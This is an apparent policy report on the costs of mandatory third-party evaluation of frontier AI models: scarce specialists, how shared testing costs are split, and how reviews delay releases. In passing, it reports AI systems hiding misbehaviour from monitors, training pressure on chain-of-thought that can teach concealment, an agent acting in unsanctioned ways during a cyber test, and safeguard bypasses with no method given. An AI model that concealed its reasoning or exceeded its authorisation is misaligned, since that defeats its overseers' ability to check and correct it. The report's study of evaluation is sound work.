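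Outside evaluators might also save the company some work. The Frontier Model Forum lists "supplementation" as one purpose of third-party assessment, meaning that outsiders add expertise or extra capacity during busy periods so that a developer doesn't need a permanent team for every risk. For example, a biosecurity specialist who designs a test for the company does work that its own staff might otherwise have to do. A statutory auditor is less likely to help like this, because auditors can't independently judge tests they designed themselves.

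It is uncertain whether mandates lead companies to hire more safety staff. Managers facing a legal deadline and heavy fines have a strong argument for a bigger budget, but if they can't fill the new jobs, they have an equally strong reason to move existing researchers onto the required work. OpenAI's vacancy shows that developers were hiring in 2026, but IBTimes UK describes the job as research into data poisoning, AI reasoning and the automation of OpenAI's own work, and doesn't connect it to a mandate.

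The type of hire matters more than the number. A technical writer can take over drafting, and a project manager can collect documents and track an evaluator's requests, but neither can explain why a test result is reliable. A company that responds to a mandate by hiring only compliance staff could report a larger safety department while its researchers have less time for research. Measuring the net effect on research time would require comparing how researchers spent their time before and after a rule took effect, and developers don't publish that information.

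### Competition for the same people

Developers, evaluators and governments all recruit from a small group of specialists. The Frontier Model Forum says that experts who can both draw out a model's full ability and understand a field such as biology "remain scarce". In the opinion article *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) writes that most researchers able to evaluate frontier systems already work for the companies that build them, and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector.

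High pay has not solved evaluators' hiring problem. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese article relaying a Business Insider interview, reports that METR was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, said that it could raise the money it needed and would ideally be many times larger, but that too few suitable people were available. Less than two weeks later, METR announced its $71 million in commitments, which supports her claim that it could raise the money.

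METR's top salary is higher than the top of OpenAI's advertised range, so METR doesn't seem to lose candidates because of basic pay alone. But the jobs may differ in seniority, and advertised ranges can leave out shares, which a company preparing for a stock market listing can offer and a nonprofit can't.

Developers sometimes hire whole teams at once. City AM's *US giant Anthropic poaches British AI firm founders in OpenAI rivalry* reports that in August 2025 Anthropic took on the three founders of HumanLoop and most of its engineers and researchers. HumanLoop made software that businesses used to test and compare language models, and told customers it would close its platform. The move gave Anthropic people with testing experience without increasing the number of such people in the industry. City AM also mentions reports of salaries of up to £340,000 for AI engineers in London, where AISI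 also recruits.

In early 2024, AISI reported that its team's combined experience in frontier AI, which it called its core performance indicator, had grown from 150 to 168 years between November and January. Later that year, it announced a San Francisco office so that people could work for it in Silicon Valley. These accounts are more than two years old, but they show a government adapting to where specialists live. The United States would face the same competition for specialists if it made a federal agency responsible for testing models.

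Training more specialists takes time, and employers also want experience. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) explains that most entry programmes run once or twice a year with short application periods, and that many winter places had already gone by October. Scale AI's *Research Scientist, Safety Post Training*, a job advertisement from a company that evaluates models for developers, asks for published research and at least three years of work on difficult machine-learning problems. Illinois passed its audit law in July 2026, and audits begin in 2028. A person who started training when the law passed would not meet Scale AI's requirements in time.

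If a mandate applies to every developer from the same date, demand can therefore rise much faster than the number of specialists. A standard approximation shows the effect on pay:

Rise in pay (%) ≈ increase in demand (%) ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

Supply elasticity is the percentage increase in available specialists when pay rises by 1%. Demand elasticity is the percentage decrease in the number employers want for the same pay rise. The table is based on an assumed 20% increase in demand from a mandate. The elasticities are also assumptions, chosen to show a market with few new entrants at first and more after several years.

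| | First year | Several years later |
|---|---|---|
| Supply elasticity | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Demand elasticity | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rise in pay | 33% | 10% |
| Rise in specialists employed | 3% | 15% |

In the first year, most of the extra money goes to people who already do this work. Pay could rise even more if the law left employers little room to cut back. With a demand elasticity of 0.2, it would rise 67% in the first year.

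Developers would pay part of this increase through their ordinary payroll rather than through auditors' invoices. If salaries rose by 10%, a company with 50 safety researchers at $370,000 each would pay an extra $1.85 million a year, even if none of those researchers spoke to an evaluator.

The 20% increase may be too high. It would be reasonable if only people with experience of frontier evaluations could do the work, but much too high if ordinary software engineers, security testers and accountants could do most of it. Who can do the work depends partly on what the law requires. Conventional auditors could do more of it if the task is to check whether a company kept its own promises, as in Illinois, than if it is to evaluate risks repeatedly, as in the Massachusetts bill. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that designs standards for AI audits, told Irwin that ongoing auditing was "a really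 intensive ask", though she thought the industry could manage it with a concerted effort.

A gradual start would give the supply of evaluators more time to grow. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer are preparing a federal bill with a transition period, during which the government would do some of the verification until there are enough private organisations to do it. This would help only if the government already had suitable staff or could train them, because hiring them from METR or the developers would leave those organisations short of staff instead.

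### What AI tools can take over

AI can already do much of the routine work, such as drafting answers from existing documents, finding inconsistencies between reports, running standard tests and searching logs for suspicious behaviour. AISI uses language models to grade answers according to experts' instructions, after comparing the models' grades with those of human experts. More recently, AISI released optstop, a tool that runs a test only until its results are precise enough. This mainly saves computing, but shorter tests also leave fewer records to read.

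How much staff time this saves inside a developer is unclear. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) describes a survey in which 132 Anthropic engineers said they could fully delegate up to 20% of their tasks to Claude, mostly tedious ones. Anthropic ran the survey in August 2025, so the figure is probably too low for current models. It also covers engineering in general, whereas evaluators often ask about decisions that nobody wrote down.

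AI tools can reduce the time staff spend reviewing logs, but people still have to read some of them. If a test produces 10,000 transcripts and a person needs five minutes to read each one, reading them all would take 833 hours. If an AI tool flags 200 for a careful 15-minute reading, and people also check a random 98 of the rest, the review would take about 58 hours.

But if reviewers find no problems in those 98 transcripts, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3% of the unflagged transcripts contain one, so the tool could have missed nearly 300. Automation saves less time when the standard of proof is stricter. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would require people to read about 3,000 unflagged transcripts without finding a problem, which would take 250 hours.

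Review is also harder when the reviewing tool resembles the model under test. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems could cover up their misbehaviour, and argued that developers should protect agent-logging tools as critical security infrastructure. A developer that used a model to check its own logs would need an independent way to verify the result. People also have to supervise tests as they run, since AISI has reported that an agent behaved in unsanctioned ways during a routine cyber test.

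Automated tests can also stop being informative as models improve. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous ability, so the company relied more on the judgement of its own researchers, which it collected through its staff survey.

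## Can the cost be separated from internal research?

The cost can be only partly separated from internal research. A developer can usually identify work it did at an outsider's request, such as answering questions. But an evaluation also relies on tests, software and records that the developer's own researchers need. Spending on those is a joint cost, meaning it serves two purposes. No mandate has yet produced accounts that divide such costs, so the evidence comes from voluntary reviews, company documents and the text of one bill.

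Internal research and external evaluation overlapped in Anthropic's staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6, which METR later reviewed. Anthropic ran the survey to decide whether the model had reached a threshold in the company's safety policy, so it would have cost the same without METR's review. Summarising the follow-up conversations with employees for METR was extra work.

### What would exist without a mandate

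Most of the software that runs tests would exist without a mandate, because developers need to know whether each version of a model is better than the last. They also test for danger under their own policies. OpenAI describes outside evaluations as a supplement to the ones it runs under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. A mandate would add the work of adapting and documenting this software for outsiders. Developers can also learn from outsiders' tests. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* quotes Anthropic's view that no single team can explore all the useful ideas for such tests.

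Developers also do elicitation without a mandate. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August update*, the company tests capabilities at maximum reasoning effort to find an upper bound. An outside evaluator might want to go further. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) suggests that Claude Opus 4 might reliably complete hour-long software tasks with a very expensive setup, such as a vote among 1,000 attempts. At $2 per attempt, roughly the average in Kapoor and colleagues' agent tests, that would cost $2,000 per task. METR didn't think success with such a setup would be strong evidence of danger, but if a mandate required it, the cost would be mostly incremental.

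Developers save checkpoints throughout training to recover from failures and study how a model changes. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI reported giving outside assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the final launch candidates. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 assessment that compared GPT-5.6 Sol with pre-release checkpoints. Developers would store these files anyway, but running an old checkpoint for an evaluator uses chips. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that customer demand exceeds Anthropic's supply of computing power, so those chips could otherwise earn revenue.

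Developers also monitor their AI agents to protect themselves, since a misbehaving agent can damage the company's systems. Most of the monitoring software and logs would therefore exist without a mandate. Developers may need new measurements to convince an outsider that the monitoring works, but they also benefit if those measurements reveal incidents the monitoring missed.

### One test programme under four accounting rules

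Suppose internal testing alone would cost a developer $9 million a year, external evaluation alone would cost $4 million, and both together would cost $10 million because they share tests and systems. The cost attributed to external evaluation then depends on how the chosen accounting rule divides the $3 million saving.

| Rule | Calculation for external evaluation | External share | Internal share |
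|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental | 10 − 9 | $1 million | $9 million |
| Stand-alone | 4 | $4 million | $6 million |
| Proportional | 10 × 4 ÷ (9 + 4) | $3.1 million | $6.9 million |
| Shapley value | (4 + 1) ÷ 2 | $2.5 million | $7.5 million |

The incremental rule counts only the costs that external evaluation adds, on the assumption that the developer would do its internal testing anyway. This gives legislators the figure they usually want, which is how much more the developer will spend because of the law. The Standard Cost Model likewise subtracts business-as-usual costs.

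The stand-alone rule measures what it would cost to evaluate a developer from scratch. That figure is useful if a regulator wants evaluators to build their own systems, or if the developer does no testing of its own. But it overstates the cost a law would add for a developer that already tests its models.

An accountant cannot apply either rule to both purposes at once, because the charges would not add up to the $10 million spent. Charging each purpose its stand-alone cost would allocate $13 million. Charging each its incremental cost would allocate only $7 million, which is $6 million for adding internal testing to external evaluation and $1 million for the reverse.

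The proportional rule divides the actual bill in proportion to what each purpose would have cost alone. It is simple, but the external share can change even when the evaluation stays the same. If the developer expanded its internal testing from $9 million to $19 million and still saved $3 million by sharing, the external share would rise from $3.1 million to $3.5 million.

The Shapley value is the average of what a purpose adds to the total cost over every order in which the purposes could be counted. External evaluation would cost $4 million if counted first and add $1 million if counted second, so its share is $2.5 million. With two purposes, this method splits the saving equally, which is fair when neither purpose has a prior claim.

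The Shapley calculation gets harder as the number of purposes grows. If the developer separated product development from internal safety work, there would be three purposes, including external evaluation. The developer would need cost estimates for seven combinations of them and would have to average over the six orders in which they could be added.

Only the $10 million total would appear in the company's accounts. The other two figures are for situations that didn't happen, so somebody has to estimate them. If the stand-alone cost of external evaluation were $6 million instead of $4 million, the proportional share would rise to $4 million and the Shapley value to $3.5 million. The incremental cost would stay at $1 million, but it depends just as heavily on the estimate for internal testing.

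People in a policy dispute can therefore quote very different costs for the same evaluation without getting any facts wrong. A supporter of the mandate has reason to quote the $1 million it adds, while an opponent has reason to quote $4 million, or to present the whole $10 million as the cost of safety testing. An evaluator who wants developers to contribute more to shared tools might prefer the Shapley value, since it gives both sides part of the saving. A developer may choose a figure to suit its audience, using the stand-alone figure to argue against a law and the incremental figure to tell customers that it already did most of the testing by choice.

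### How the FRONTIER Act avoids the split

Internal and external evaluation costs are not separated under the FRONTIER Act's test for which companies count as large. The U.S. House of Representatives text defines AI-related development expenditures as amounts attributable to "development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security, or evaluation" of AI. These amounts count whether the company expenses them immediately or spreads them over several years.

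This broad definition prevents some gaming. Suppose a developer with enough revenue to qualify spent $992 million on other AI development over three years and $10 million on the shared test programme. Its total of $1.002 billion would exceed the $1 billion threshold for annual audits. If the bill excluded external evaluation, the company would stay above the threshold under the incremental rule but fall below it under any of the other three, so the choice of accounting method would decide whether it needed an auditor.

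The drawback is that a company could comply with the definition without working out what external evaluation cost. The spending figure would show that a developer was large enough to regulate, but it would not help a legislator who later wanted to know whether the audits were expensive.

### What METR's requests added at Anthropic

METR's 2025 review is the best available example of how the work divides, because it describes three kinds of non-public evidence: existing documents, written answers and interviews. The existing documents included sample data from earlier alignment tests and the internal evidence behind Anthropic's decision that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for autonomy. Anthropic had produced these for its own purposes, so their cost was mostly business as usual, but someone still had to find them and check that they were safe to share.

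The cost of the written answers was mostly incremental. METR asked Anthropic to confirm ten assumptions, for instance that no training had silently reduced a relevant capability and that METR could see the model's raw reasoning. It then asked for more detail in five areas, including how Anthropic checked the accuracy of its monitoring.

The interviews were extra work too. Anthropic asked on Slack for volunteers who knew the subject, so that METR could compare the company's answers with those of employees who hadn't seen them. METR had interviewed only one employee by the time it published.

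Some of this incremental work also produced useful research. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure can teach a model to hide misbehaviour from anyone who reads its reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible. It revised parts of its report and later published how it had addressed the problem for three models.

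METR's question caused that investigation, so the incremental rule would assign all of its cost to the external evaluation. But Anthropic also learned something about its own training. A fair account of the mandate would count the hours as a cost and the discovery as a benefit, because counting only the hours would make the most productive question in the review look like one of the most wasteful.

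Work done for one review can also be used in the next. For its 2026 review of Anthropic's section on automated research, METR reused answers to more than two dozen questions from an earlier review. If those answers took 72 hours, as assumed in the previous section, counting all of those hours toward the earlier review would understate the work behind the later one. Splitting them equally would assign 36 hours to each. A regulator that estimated the cost of annual audits from a company's first one could overstate the cost of later ones.

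Evaluators have joint costs too. For its own research, METR had measured how long a task Claude models can complete, and the results informed both reviews. It had also used a similar list of assumptions when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5. A fee that covered only the hours spent on one client would leave out the cost of building tools the evaluator uses for every client.

### Goodfire's two roles at OpenAI

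Goodfire's work at OpenAI is even harder to divide, because it is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. According to the announcement Mowshowitz quotes, the main objective is "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment", though Goodfire will also publish some of its findings. Debugging a training run is ordinary development work, and Goodfire's *Our Series B* describes its platform as a "model design environment", which suggests a tool for building models as well as checking them.

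OpenAI seems to have wanted Goodfire's technology for its own use. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese article relaying a report by The Information, says that an OpenAI executive proposed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, over four times its February 2026 valuation. OpenAI was investigating safety incidents at the time and hoped Goodfire's methods would help it understand its models' behavior. Goodfire's managers thought the company could be worth more if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several developers.

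A company willing to discuss that price would probably have paid for Goodfire's help without a mandate. Using the same work as an external evaluation could then add almost no cost, little more than that of reviewing what Goodfire publishes. But OpenAI also says its new assessments, including Goodfire's, support its commitments under the White House Accord, according to ITPro. The same contract can therefore count as research in OpenAI's budget and as outside assessment in its public commitments.

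Legislators would have to decide whether such work satisfies a mandate. If it does, developers could meet part of their duty very cheaply, but the public might learn little, because the main reports go to the developer. Financial ties could also be a problem. According to IT之家, Anthropic invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025. If Anthropic still holds that stake, the FRONTIER Act's ban on financial interests between a developer and its auditor would bar Goodfire from auditing Anthropic.

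### The baseline moves

Even under the incremental rule, the cost attributed to the law changes over time, because it depends on what the company would have done without the law. The table uses the same invented costs and assumes a law that requires both internal testing and external evaluation.

| What the company would do without the law | Cost without the law | Cost with the law | Cost added by the law |
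|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of testing | $10 million | $10 million | $0 |
| Internal testing only | $9 million | $10 million | $1 million |
| Neither | $0 | $10 million | $10 million |

The leading American companies have been moving towards the arrangement in the first row. By April 2026, OpenAI and other developers were letting government institutes and private evaluators test models before release, as Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes. A law that only required companies to continue this would add little to their costs.

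The same article reports that, after six hours of expert effort, AISI found a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards that worked across many kinds of request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final version of the safeguards. If a mandate required evaluators to verify such fixes before release, developers would have to pay for another round of testing that the voluntary system did not guarantee.

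Other developers may be closer to the last row. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reports that DeepSeek released its V3.2 model without mentioning any safety testing in the release documents. DeepSeek may have tested the model and kept the results private, in which case the law would cost it less than outsiders expect. An industry-wide average cost would hide these differences.

Companies might also cut testing later. Suppose a developer pays for both kinds of testing today, but there is a 30% chance that it would drop its $1 million external evaluation next year to save money or release a model sooner. The expected cost of a mandate would then be 30% of $1 million, or $300,000. The estimate would be zero if we assumed the company would keep testing as it does now, and $1 million if we assumed it would certainly stop.

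A developer may invite evaluators in before a law takes effect because it expects a mandate or hopes to prevent one. Officials who then count that testing as part of the baseline will conclude that the law costs almost nothing, although the threat of the law caused some of the spending. Interviewing the company's managers may not settle the matter, since they may not know what they would have done without that threat.

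Analysts have to measure costs and benefits against the same baseline. If companies would have done all the testing anyway, the law adds no cost, but what the tests find doesn't count as a benefit of the law either. The law's benefit in that case is that it prevents companies from stopping.

### Should evaluators have their own systems?

Some overlap may be undesirable even if it saves money. An evaluator who relies on a developer's tests can miss what those tests miss, and one who relies on the developer's answers can repeat its mistakes. Anthropic's first answer about chain-of-thought pressure could have misled METR if METR had not asked for details. METR also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computing power used to train newer models. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that conversations with employees help evaluators learn what they are missing.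 This is harder if the company chooses which employees evaluators can talk to.

The main argument against full separation is that it duplicates costs. In the example, an evaluator who shared nothing with the developer would add $4 million in costs instead of $1 million. Full separation could also produce worse tests. METR considered checking Anthropic's monitoring with its own collection of agent misbehaviour, but concluded after talking to Anthropic's researchers that this probably wouldn't be informative, because the monitoring was designed to detect different things. Without that conversation, METR might have spent money on a test that revealed little.

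A cheaper compromise is to share infrastructure but keep judgement separate. The developer could supply the checkpoints, computing and logs, while the evaluator chose the questions, designed the most important tests and scored the results. METR's planned assessment at OpenAI works somewhat like this, though only within a single training run. If sharing infrastructure accounted for $2 million of the $3 million saving, this kind of evaluation would add $2 million to the developer's costs. That is $1 million more than sharing everything, for the extra independence, and $2 million less than sharing nothing.

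The FRONTIER Act would require some separation for the largest developers. An applicant for a licence as an independent verification organization would have to submit a plan setting out its own benchmarks, metrics and methods, and could lose its licence if technological change made them obsolete. The annual auditor would instead check whether the company had followed its own framework, so it could use far more of the company's existing records. The two assessments would therefore probably share different proportions of their cost with internal research, and a single estimate for both would be misleading.

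### Records that would allow a better split

Public accounts aren't nearly detailed enough to show the cost of evaluation. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic says in its IPO filing that all its work draws on one pool of computing power, but it doesn't explain how it allocates that pool among model training, other research and paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. The filing also doesn't disclose spending on safety research, according to *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* in The Indian Express.

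Anthropic can divide its computing by purpose. According to a company blog post cited by the Indian Express, safety received 6% of the computing used for AI research and development in a sample week in July. The share was 12% for the part of that research driven by AI. If the 6% share held for the whole half-year and applied to the full $5.93 billion, it would come to about $356 million. This estimate is rough, because testing may be concentrated in the weeks before a release and "safety" covers much more than evaluation. An error of one percentage point in the share would change the estimate by $59 million, nearly six times the cost of the whole test programme in the example.

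Separating the costs more accurately would require records of individual tasks. Before an evaluator arrived, the developer could list the tests it already planned to run and their expected cost. During the evaluation, staff could mark each piece of work as existing, adapted for the evaluator or done only because the evaluator asked. They could label computing jobs the same way to track chip use. Afterwards, the company could record whether its own researchers used the results, for instance to repair a monitoring system. The evaluator could keep its own list of requests, which would make it harder for the company to exaggerate the cost of the evaluation.

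These records would be fairly cheap to keep. If ten employees each spent ten minutes a day on them during a four-month evaluation, the work would take about 142 hours and cost about $25,000, at the $178 an hour calculated earlier for a safety researcher. The company could give the details to a regulator in confidence and publish only the totals, since a full list of tests and computing jobs would reveal its research plans.

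Better records would reduce the uncertainty but not remove it. They could show that an evaluator's questions took 300 hours to answer, or that a test was already on the company's schedule. But how much of a shared test's cost to attribute to the evaluator would still depend on the question the accountant is trying to answer.

The cost of external evaluation could also become harder to separate from internal research if the rules change. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the revised FRONTIER Act would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. An auditor would have to examine how the developer does its research, using records its researchers may already keep to measure their own progress.

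## Does mandatory evaluation slow development and release?

Mandatory evaluation slows developers down only if they have to wait for the result. No American law yet makes a release conditional on an outside evaluation, so the evidence comes from voluntary tests, two model families that the US government delayed in 2026, and the regulation of medicines.

### Training, internal use and public release

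Delaying training postpones the model and probably its successors. Delaying internal use keeps employees from working with a model that already exists, which matters most when they would use it to build the next one. Delaying public release postpones sales, but the company's research can continue.

An annual audit need not delay training or sales, because the company can continue both while the auditor checks its records. It can still cause delay indirectly. If a company's published framework promises outside testing before every release, an audit makes it harder to skip that testing when a launch is running late. The FRONTIER Act's audits and assessments would work in much the same way, though the newsletter Amuse on X points out that the bill also allows emergency restrictions when catastrophic risk is imminent.

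Requiring approval before release can delay a finished model, as the NSA review in the American AI Security Act would. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants rules that also apply earlier in development. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei, in an essay of 30 November 2026, proposed that companies assess risks before they train a frontier model or use it internally. He also proposed that regulators be able to block training, internal use or release.

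| Requirement | Training | Internal use | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual audit (Illinois, New York) | No | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Emergency orders only | Emergency orders only | Emergency orders only |
| EU Code of Practice | No | No | If the evaluation runs late |
| American AI Security Act | No | No | Yes |
| California expert report | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |
| Amodei's proposal | Yes | Yes | Yes |

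### A formula for the delay

If a company can't release a model until it passes an outside test, the expected delay is:

Expected delay = max(0, q + T − S) + p(F + R)

Here q is the wait for an evaluator, T is the length of the test, and S is the time the company's own final checks take anyway. p is the chance that the model fails, F is the time to fix it, and R is the time to retest it. The first term is zero if the evaluator finishes before the company does, since the company wouldn't have released the model any sooner without the evaluation.

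Suppose the external test takes four weeks, which matches the 20 business days in the AEF-1 standard, and runs alongside the company's own checks, which take three. Suppose also that a quarter of models fail, and that fixing and retesting them takes another four weeks. The expected delay is then (4 − 3) + 0.25 × 4 = 2 weeks, or 5 weeks if the model first waits three weeks in a queue.

Waits would vary widely around the average. Without a queue, three in four models would wait one week and the fourth would wait five. The queue would add three weeks to each, making the waits four and eight weeks. A company that has to announce a launch date in advance would need to allow for eight weeks.

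The formula assumes that the model passes its second test and that the evaluator can start that test at once. If a failed model had to rejoin the three-week queue, the expected delay would rise from 5 weeks to 5.75. But the company's own checks would have caught some of the failures without the mandate. If they caught half, only 12.5% of models would wait longer because of the mandate, and the expected delay would fall by half a week.

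A developer can also start the evaluation earlier, for instance on a checkpoint from late in training. But the evaluator then tests a model that differs from the released version and may have to repeat some of the work.

The wait for an evaluator could easily become the largest part of the delay. If requests reach one evaluation team at random and every test takes the same time, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait:

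q = T × u ÷ (2 × (1 − u))

If each test takes four weeks and the evaluation team is busy 60% of the time, developers wait an average of three weeks for a test to start. The average wait rises to eight weeks if the team is busy 80% of the time, and to 18 weeks at 90%. Developers could shorten these waits by booking ahead, but many requests could arrive at once if developers rushed to respond to each other's launches.

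Amuse on X compares the shortage of evaluators to a city where only three firms may inspect bridges and every appointment takes nine months. It recommends that Congress require evaluators to publish their waiting times, and that Congress decide whether a developer can take valid results from one evaluator to another. The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office study the assessor market's capacity every year, but a shortage could delay several models before the first study came out.

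### What a week of delay costs

Assume that a new model would add $7 billion a year to a developer's revenue, that half of this would be profit after the cost of serving customers, and that sales would be even throughout the year. Assume also that the company never recovers sales it misses during the delay. Each week of delay then costs:

$7 billion × 50% ÷ 52 ≈ $67 million

The two-week delay would cost about $135 million and the five-week delay about $337 million. A single day would cost $9.6 million, more than nine times the labour cost of six assessors for four months. If these assumptions are even roughly right, the evaluator's fee is a minor part of the cost of any mandate that delays a release.

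The estimate may be too high. The $7 billion should include only revenue the company would not earn without the new model, and customers waiting for a new model often keep paying for the old one. If 60% of the new model's sales would have gone to older models, the loss falls to $27 million a week. Anthropic's IPO filing describes more demand than the company can supply, so the chips reserved for a late model could serve other customers in the meantime. If the same rule delays every frontier developer, fewer customers will leave for a rival.

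The estimate may also be too low, because models don't lead for long. Epoch AI has found that the top model on its index of AI capabilities stays there for a median of about seven weeks. A five-week delay would use up most of that time if rivals kept to their schedules. If half of the year's $3.5 billion profit came from those seven weeks, each week lost would cost $250 million. But the index measures ability rather than sales, and customers don't switch models every time the ranking changes.

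The same arithmetic helps explain a dispute over how long the voluntary government review in President Trump's June 2026 executive order should last. The original draft provided for up to 90 days of access, technology companies wanted 14, and the final order provides for up to 30, according to NDTV's *Trump Orders AI Developers To Share Models With Government Before Release*. The table assumes that the government uses the whole period, the company's own three weeks of checks run at the same time, and the model passes.

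| Review period | Added delay | Forgone profit |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days (companies' request) | none | none |
| 30 days (final order) | 1.3 weeks | $87 million |
| 60 days (American AI Security Act, with extension) | 5.6 weeks | $375 million |
| 90 days (original draft) | 9.9 weeks | $663 million |

### How long outside tests take in practice

Four weeks is longer than many outside evaluators get under voluntary arrangements. SecureBio had four days with OpenAI's Astra, and Kasten said the usual notice was 10 to 14 days.

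The tiered system that AISI described in 2024 suggests that an evaluator would test worrying models for longer. An ordinary model would need only the automated first tier, which would take no more than two weeks. A worrying model would go on to a second tier of one to two weeks, and possibly to a third, which may include studies of how much the model helps people with dangerous tasks. If the third tier took four weeks, testing would take six to eight weeks in total. A developer wouldn't know how long testing would take until it had the early results.

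Experts' time limits the schedule more than computing does. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes automated attacks on the model's safeguards that used more than 700,000 GPU-hours (measured in Nvidia A100s), or about three days on 10,000 such chips. In total, OpenAI spent several weeks finding and fixing weaknesses, and outside experts were still attacking the model after the first customers had access.

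The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had completed more than 40 model assessments by May 2026, and all five major American developers had agreed to take part, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The total doesn't show how long each assessment took or whether it delayed a release. In June, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

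Outsiders know even less about reviews under the June order. The administration finished its testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The administration later declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

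The process under the order may also take longer than 30 days. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a procedure in which a developer first submits a model so that the government can decide whether it is a "covered frontier model". Only covered models are then reviewed, for up to 30 days. The benchmark for that decision is classified, so a developer may not be able to predict whether its model will qualify.

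Britain's AISI has no power to delay a model's release. It had tested several models before release by 2024, but companies can stop cooperating. In September 2026, Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cited reports that neither company would let AISI test their new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined. Retests can also be skipped in a voluntary system, as largely happened with GPT-5.5's final safeguards, so past testing times are a poor guide to the delay under a mandate that required retesting.

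### What happened when drug regulators hired more reviewers

The best evidence on review queues comes from drug regulation. In 1992, Congress let the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge drug companies fees and use the money to hire reviewers. In return, the FDA accepted targets for how quickly it would act on applications. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001.

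Carpenter, Chernew and colleagues (2003), in *Approval Times for New Drugs*, attributed the faster approvals to the number of reviewers, whether fees or taxes paid for them. Extra staff can have such a large effect because of how waits grow in the queueing formula. If one AI evaluation team is busy 80% of the time, developers wait eight weeks. A second team that took half of the requests would cut the wait to 1.3 weeks.

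*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data, so the finding is uncertain, but a deadline may also lead an evaluator to approve an AI model it would otherwise have examined further.

The comparison with FDA drug review has limits. A drug reviewer mostly studies results from trials the company has already run, while an AI evaluator often has to run the tests. Drugs also sell for years under patent, whereas several generations of AI models would come out during even the improved review time of 14 months. An AI regulator would therefore need to be far faster than the FDA from the start.

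### Who caused the delays of 2026

Companies themselves chose many of the longest delays of 2026, and delays that would have happened without a mandate should not be attributed to it. The table covers the main cases.

| Case | What waited | Who decided | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Public release | Anthropic | No fixed end |
| Claude Fable 5 | Access after launch | US government | 19 days |
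| GPT-5.6 | Broad release | OpenAI, at the government's request | 13 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Public release | OpenAI | No fixed end |
| Anthropic's next model | Pre-training | Anthropic | At least six weeks |

OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra in September because of its own researchers' security concerns. Beaumont reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. The release would have been late whether or not an outside evaluator had reached the same conclusion.

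Anthropic moved the start of pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January to allow time to protect its model weights and improve alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. The company also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei could extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic has also paused general releases of new advanced models. The company will now delay internal use as well, waiting 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones.

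GPT-5.6 is the clearest case of outsiders delaying a release. OpenAI launched it on 26 June for a small group of partners because the government had asked for a limited start. Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* reports that CAISI ran more tests and that OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The public launch followed 13 days later, on 9 July. On the assumptions above, a delay of that length would cost up to $125 million, but the true loss was probably smaller because the partners could already use the model and OpenAI was still testing it.

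Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June after several weeks of testing. The US government, AISI, private groups and Anthropic's own teams had spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards. On 12 June, the government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that the company would have to disable both models for everyone. The company understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

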